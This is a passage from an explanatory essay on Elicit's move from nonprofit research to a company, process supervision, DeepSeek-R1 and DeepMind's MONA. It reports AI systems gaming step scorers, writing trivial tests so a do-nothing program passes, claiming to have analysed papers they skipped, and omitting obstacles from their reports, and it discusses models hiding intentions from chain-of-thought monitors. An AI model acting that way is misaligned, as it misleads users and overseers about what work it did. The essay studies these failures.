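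The founders returned to the podcast in April 2024 and spent less than two and a half minutes on the segment headed "Nonprofit to for-profit", according to The Cognitive Revolution's timestamps. Byun was equally brief with Latent Space that month. She said the change was "really not that eventful" because the nonprofit had already been releasing something every week and working like a product company. She said Elicit would be "opinionated" about how it made money, but she expected little conflict, since a tool that didn't help people discover the truth wouldn't sell.

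This is a believable description of the team's working week, but it leaves out who could now object if the team drifted from its purpose. A grant-maker that cares about AI safety can decline to renew a grant when the safety work stops, but an investor may be delighted with a company that has stopped that work and is growing quickly.

### How much factored cognition survived

Stuhlmüller also played down the change of direction. He told Latent Space that the approach was in many ways still the same, because Elicit was building a structure around powerful models to put them to good use. Much of the product fits his account, since Elicit broke a literature review into small tasks and let users inspect the results of each.

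A systematic review is a literature review that follows a fixed and reproducible procedure, so the work is already divided into steps. Factored cognition was meant for questions that have no such procedure. In a systematic review, a team starts with perhaps 10,000 papers and narrows them down to a few hundred or fewer. Two people then extract the details from each paper, and a third reviews their work. Byun said a review typically takes about five people more than a year, and that its structure makes it easy to automate.

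Elicit tried that in early 2021 with a feature called composite tasks, which let GPT-3 brainstorm research questions, break each into subquestions, and keep branching. Byun said it didn't work and was "kind of overwhelming". She did not say whether GPT-3 divided the questions badly or people couldn't manage the tree of questions. The second was certainly a problem, since Ought wrote in 2022 that its records of such processes could be very large and oddly shaped, with masses of information at every point, and that it was still looking for a good way to display them.

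At the end of 2022 the team tried again with a general system for many research workflows, but never narrowed the problem enough. In early 2023 it took up the idea of computational notebooks, documents in which data scientists write code in small blocks and see the result of each before adding another. Byun counted the notebooks that Elicit launched in 2024 as the fourth attempt. A user adds a step, such as a paper search, a data extraction or a list of concepts, and builds on the result. Stuhlmüller preferred this to a chatbot because a user can test a process on a few papers and then run it on 10,000.

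So the person using the notebook decides how to divide the work. That fits Wentworth's doubts about decomposition better than Ought's hopes for it, but the founders hadn't given up those hopes. Stuhlmüller expected models to learn to predict which step a user would add next, and to start taking that step for the user once the predictions were almost always right.

Longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once, also weakened the old method. When Elicit answered from a single passage, the source of the answer was clear. If a model reads the whole paper, Elicit has to find a supporting quotation afterwards, and that passage may not be the one that produced the answer. Stuhlmüller suggested deleting a passage and asking again to see whether the answer changed, but that is expensive. Byun described the result as a shift from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation.

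Ought had made the same shift in its 2019 experiments, so the later version is still recognisably the founders' programme. But it drops much of what they had asked for in 2022, because a checker who finds a matching quotation has checked the answer without checking the reading that led to it.

### Depending on customers

The reader who asked about misuse in 2022 also asked whether Ought had considered focusing less on building a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems. Ought replied that as a nonprofit it had "no obligation" to succeed commercially and would pursue success only as far as it furthered aligned reasoning. The spin-off removed that protection, because a public benefit corporation may put its mission ahead of profit but still has to pay its staff.

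By paying for Elicit, customers also showed that the tool was worth something to them, which grants could not do. According to Latent Space, the company passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue four months after launch. The most demanding customers wanted much of what the founders had wanted in 2022. Someone conducting a systematic review has to defend each step to others, so a fluent answer with no visible source is nearly useless to them. Byun's belief that the mission and the business support each other seems right in this market, where Elicit chose to concentrate. It is less convincing for casual users, who may prefer a quick answer they never check.

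The drawback of becoming a company is that few people pay for help with long-range forecasts, policy or alignment research, the work for which the founders had most wanted process supervision. Elicit started with forecasting and left it within months, but it did so because of what users needed, long before it had investors. Since then, money has drawn it towards industry. In February 2025 it raised another $22 million "to expand beyond academia", and by April 2026 it had held more than 500 conversations with large drug companies.

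Some critics doubt that any product can prove much about safety. In 2026 the pseudonymous writer plex argued in *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* that making Anthropic's Claude friendly is a different problem from making it safe to build a superintelligence, and that solving the first does not ensure a good future. The objection also applies to Elicit, though the post is not about it. A literature-review tool can become very reliable without anyone learning whether its design would restrain a system inclined to deceive its users. Ought's best answer is that a popular process-based product would at least give developers a working alternative to copy.

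Customers were never likely to be interested in some of Ought's most important open questions, such as whether deeper trees of argument help people judge claims. After September 2023, most of the staff who might have run the next experiment worked for Elicit.

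## Reasoning models and Elicit's revised approach, 2025 and 2026

While Elicit was building a business on steps that people can inspect, AI developers were getting remarkable results without dictating the steps their models took. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave an unusually full account of how to train one.

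### Rewarding the answer

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. A program compared the model's final number with the correct one, or ran its code against test cases. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning from its answer, but not for the quality of its reasoning. DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates people's worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

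For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training favoured the ones that beat the group's average. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its advantage was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. An attempt's advantage applies to every part of it, so if a right attempt contains two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both.

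This hardly mattered on contest mathematics. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to stop, write "wait" and recheck its work. DeepSeek hadn't taught it to do that, though the web pages the model had learned from contained plenty of worked reasoning.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through. For R1, the model that followed, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Lightman and colleagues had hoped that the safer method would not lower performance at all.

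DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and reported that it was unsuccessful. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, models are poor judges of whether an intermediate step is right, and people are too slow to judge enough of them. Using a learned judge can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Because this can happen whether the judge looks at steps or results, DeepSeek also avoided learned judges of final answers when it trained its models on reasoning problems.

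### Training against a step scorer

Lightman and colleagues never trained a model against their step scorer. Later researchers trained models against such scorers, and the models exploited them. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of calculating the reward penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, leaving no separate steps to check. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a slower failure, in which the step scorer's ratings rose throughout training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) ranks rewards based on known correct answers as the hardest to game, and describes models padding their work with wordy, empty steps to get higher scores from a step scorer.

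These results count against one of the founders' 2022 claims, that process supervision would leave a system with no overall score to game, because the sum of the step scores is an overall score. The founders could fairly reply that they had imagined supervisors who understood what each component was for, rather than a neural network that estimates whether a line looks right. But people can't rate millions of steps, so a developer who wants to use process supervision at scale will probably end up using a neural network.

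The founders' short-term argument has held up much better. They had warned that AI would first get good at tasks that give quick feedback. DeepSeek expected its method to let AI surpass people at tasks with a reliable checker, and called tasks without one, such as writing, an open challenge. When it trained R1 on general requests, it used a model trained to predict people's preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

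### MONA

Also in January 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which described a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". This method was much closer to what Karnofsky had proposed and Byrnes had criticised. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended task decomposition against Wentworth.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that come later, so training can reinforce a move that sets up a trick several steps ahead. MONA cuts off the later rewards. At each step i, the agent learns to maximise only

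rᵢ(immediate) + rᵢ(approval),

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may take as long as necessary, and could even run a prediction market, but must not look at what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn long plans this way, provided the overseer can see the point of each step.

In one experiment, a small Gemini model had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases and was rewarded if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote a program, which the researchers scored on the model's own tests. If the problem were to count how often a word appears in a text, the model could use texts without that word in every test. These tests would all be correct, and a program that always returns zero would pass them.

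With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned this kind of trick. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the reward for the program couldn't reinforce the earlier choice of tests. The model's measured reward was lower, but it did much better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

The ordinary method in this comparison also rewarded every step, as process supervision does. So a developer who scores each step can still train a model to cheat across several steps, if later scores also count toward earlier actions.

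MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand, which was Byrnes's main complaint. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that drawback for much more capable future systems, but advised against training current ones this way because they could do only limited harm.

### A hundred toxicology papers

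Byun and Stuhlmüller returned to Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in June 2026 for the episode *Radically Better Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller described a test from about two days earlier, in which Elicit's team asked several research agents, including Claude and ChatGPT, to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicology risks of a type of cancer drug. When the team then asked how many papers they had actually analysed, the agents replied apologetically that they had not analysed 100. Someone who read only the finished analysis wouldn't have noticed. Stuhlmüller blamed the agents' training, which rewards results that look right.

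This is an anecdote, and Elicit sells a product meant to fix the problem it describes. Stuhlmüller didn't say how many papers the agents had read, which versions he meant or how often the team repeated the test. He included Elicit among the tools the team tried but didn't say how it answered. The agents' confessions are weak evidence because, as he said later in the conversation, models give way to almost any pushback. A log of the files each agent opened would have settled the matter.

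Elicit's remedy is a small programming language. The agent decides how to tackle a question, but it has to write its plan as a program that calls other agents, for example to screen a set of papers and then extract certain figures from every paper that passes. Elicit then runs the program as written, so if the plan is to screen 10,000 papers, no model can stop after 30 and write a plausible summary of the rest. Byun promised that the process would treat the fifth paper and the 9,999th alike, and said no other model could guarantee that. Stuhlmüller was more cautious, noting that Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties.

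The guarantee is that each step happens, but a step can still go badly. A model that screens papers with 98% accuracy will misjudge about 200 of the 10,000. The agent may also write a bad workflow, which Elicit will carry out as written. Users chose the steps in the 2024 notebooks, but now a model often does. Wentworth's doubt about whether anyone can reliably find good ways to divide a new problem therefore applies more directly to Elicit now. The founders gave no figures on how good the agent's workflows are.

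Byun said Elicit had begun rebuilding the product around agents in March or April 2025. She worried about Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson," the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. A system that was too rigid would waste the models' abilities, but one that was too loose would bring back the toxicology problem.

Elicit also develops its own software through a fixed sequence of steps. An employee marks a feature request with an emoji, and a system called the Line writes a specification, builds the feature, records a video of a test, reviews the code and releases it. The system alerts a person if the specification is incomplete or the change looks too complex. It merges perhaps 30 to 50 changes a week with no human involvement. Stuhlmüller said the difficulty was determining when to involve a person. Elicit can't let models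 decide freely which changes are safe to review automatically if they are right only 80% of the time, because the mistakes would break the live product.

### Checking without rereading everything

Labenz worried that plans for controlling advanced AI rely too heavily on reading a model's chain of thought. If developers train a model to keep bad intentions out of that text, it may keep the intentions and stop writing them down. Stuhlmüller distinguished the chain of thought from tool calls, which are the model's requests to open a file, run a search or use another program. He didn't know how far to trust the chain of thought, and said OpenAI mostly no longer shows it to customers. Tool calls are still visible and show what the model did.

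His example was a new paper that a model can't have seen in training. If the log has no record of the model opening the methods section, its claims about the study's methods must be based on something else. A model that did open the section may still have ignored it, so tool calls are better evidence that a model skipped a step than that it did the step carefully. They are still enough to catch the failure in the toxicology test.

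Byun drew a different lesson from working with ICE, Ought's tool for recording calls to a language model. She found that going through the steps in order is an inefficient way to find a fault and doesn't scale. She preferred independent checks, such as whether the claims in an answer are consistent and how much the conclusion changes when one input changes. This is a considerable retreat from the 2022 idea of trusting a system because people can follow each step.

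Stuhlmüller wants a model's output to include what he calls a certificate, something that lets a reader confirm the reasoning was sound without having watched it. In mathematics, a formal proof does this. Elsewhere, a certificate might combine citations with an account of what would change the conclusion, though he called the field very underdeveloped. Some answers are hard to certify this way. A model that finds a paper refuting a claim can show the paper, but if it reports that no such paper exists, the only possible evidence is a record of a search that would have found one, so the reader still has to check the process.

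He also distinguished checks on a finished model from rewards used in training. A model in training will exploit any flaw in its reward, as happened with the step scorers, but an imperfect check on a finished model can still catch mistakes. Elicit does a little fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency, but doesn't train its own large models. It can therefore make progress with imperfect checks, while the companies that train large models face a harder version of the problem.

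Stuhlmüller guessed that those companies grade final outputs against detailed rubrics and rarely evaluate the process. He said the choice between improving checks on outputs and improving checks on the process was "still open". In 2022 he and Byun had urged developers to choose process before it was too late.

### Models that people can open

Stuhlmüller's other project began with a friend's cancer. He ran several searches in Elicit and still had about 5,000 relevant papers after filtering. He doubted that a language model could reason coherently about all of them at once. He also worried that models' estimates were unstable. A model might put the chance that a clinical trial fails at 30%, then revise it as soon as someone mentions the average failure rate, which an expert would already have considered.

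Elicit is experimenting with what Stuhlmüller calls world models, though he doesn't much like the name. These are explicit records of what the evidence implies, which a language model builds and revises as it reads. A world model for a drug might be a diagram of the events that must happen in a cell for the drug to work, and one for a business plan might be a spreadsheet. Much of Stuhlmüller's own model of Elicit consists of ordinary database tables. He wants to use world models to predict what will happen, what a different treatment would do, and what would have happened if a past choice had been different. The answers should agree because they all come from the same record.

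The record is appealing because a person can open and correct it, which nobody can do with knowledge stored in a neural network's weights. But several records of the same subject can contradict each other, and a model may use the spreadsheet at one time and the diagram at another. Stuhlmüller said Elicit hadn't solved this problem.

He was more hopeful that models would go on reasoning in words at all. He had expected models that think in raw numbers to do better than they have, and guessed that words help by correcting errors. A listener can round a slightly garbled word to the nearest real one, which would keep small mistakes from building up over a long chain of reasoning. He hoped nobody would succeed in getting models to reason in raw numbers instead.

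### Evidence from outside the company

Independent tests give reason for caution about Elicit's search for studies, which comes before all this checking. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses Using Four Case Studies*, ran Elicit's paid review feature on the questions of four completed reviews. On average, it found about 40% of the studies those reviews had included, while the original searches found about 95%. However, about 42% of Elicit's results belonged in the review, compared with under 8% for the original searches, and it found a few studies that those searches had missed.

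Lau and Golder tested a fixed review procedure, not the agents of 2026, and their sample of four reviews is small. Even so, missing three studies in five disqualifies Elicit as the sole tool for a systematic review, however carefully it extracts data from the papers it finds. The founders didn't offer a comparable figure for the new agents. They mentioned an internal comparison in which Claude Opus extracted data more accurately than Gemini, while Gemini led by at least five points on the share of claims that the evidence directly supported.

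The toxicology anecdote has better support from OpenAI, which has an incentive to play the problem down. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as before. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so part of this problem may have a much simpler fix than a new programming language. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), thought Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but it matches Stuhlmüller's diagnosis.

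Checking a process in advance also requires someone who can tell a promising plan from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored again. The final test included only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models were close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

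The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the original reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Models approved weak proposals 74% of the time, and telling them to be stricter mostly replaced mistaken approvals with mistaken rejections.

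This matters for any scheme in which an overseer approves steps before seeing their results, including MONA and the one the founders proposed in 2022. If models can't yet judge research plans, people have to, and they aren't very good at it either. Before they talked to each other, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time.
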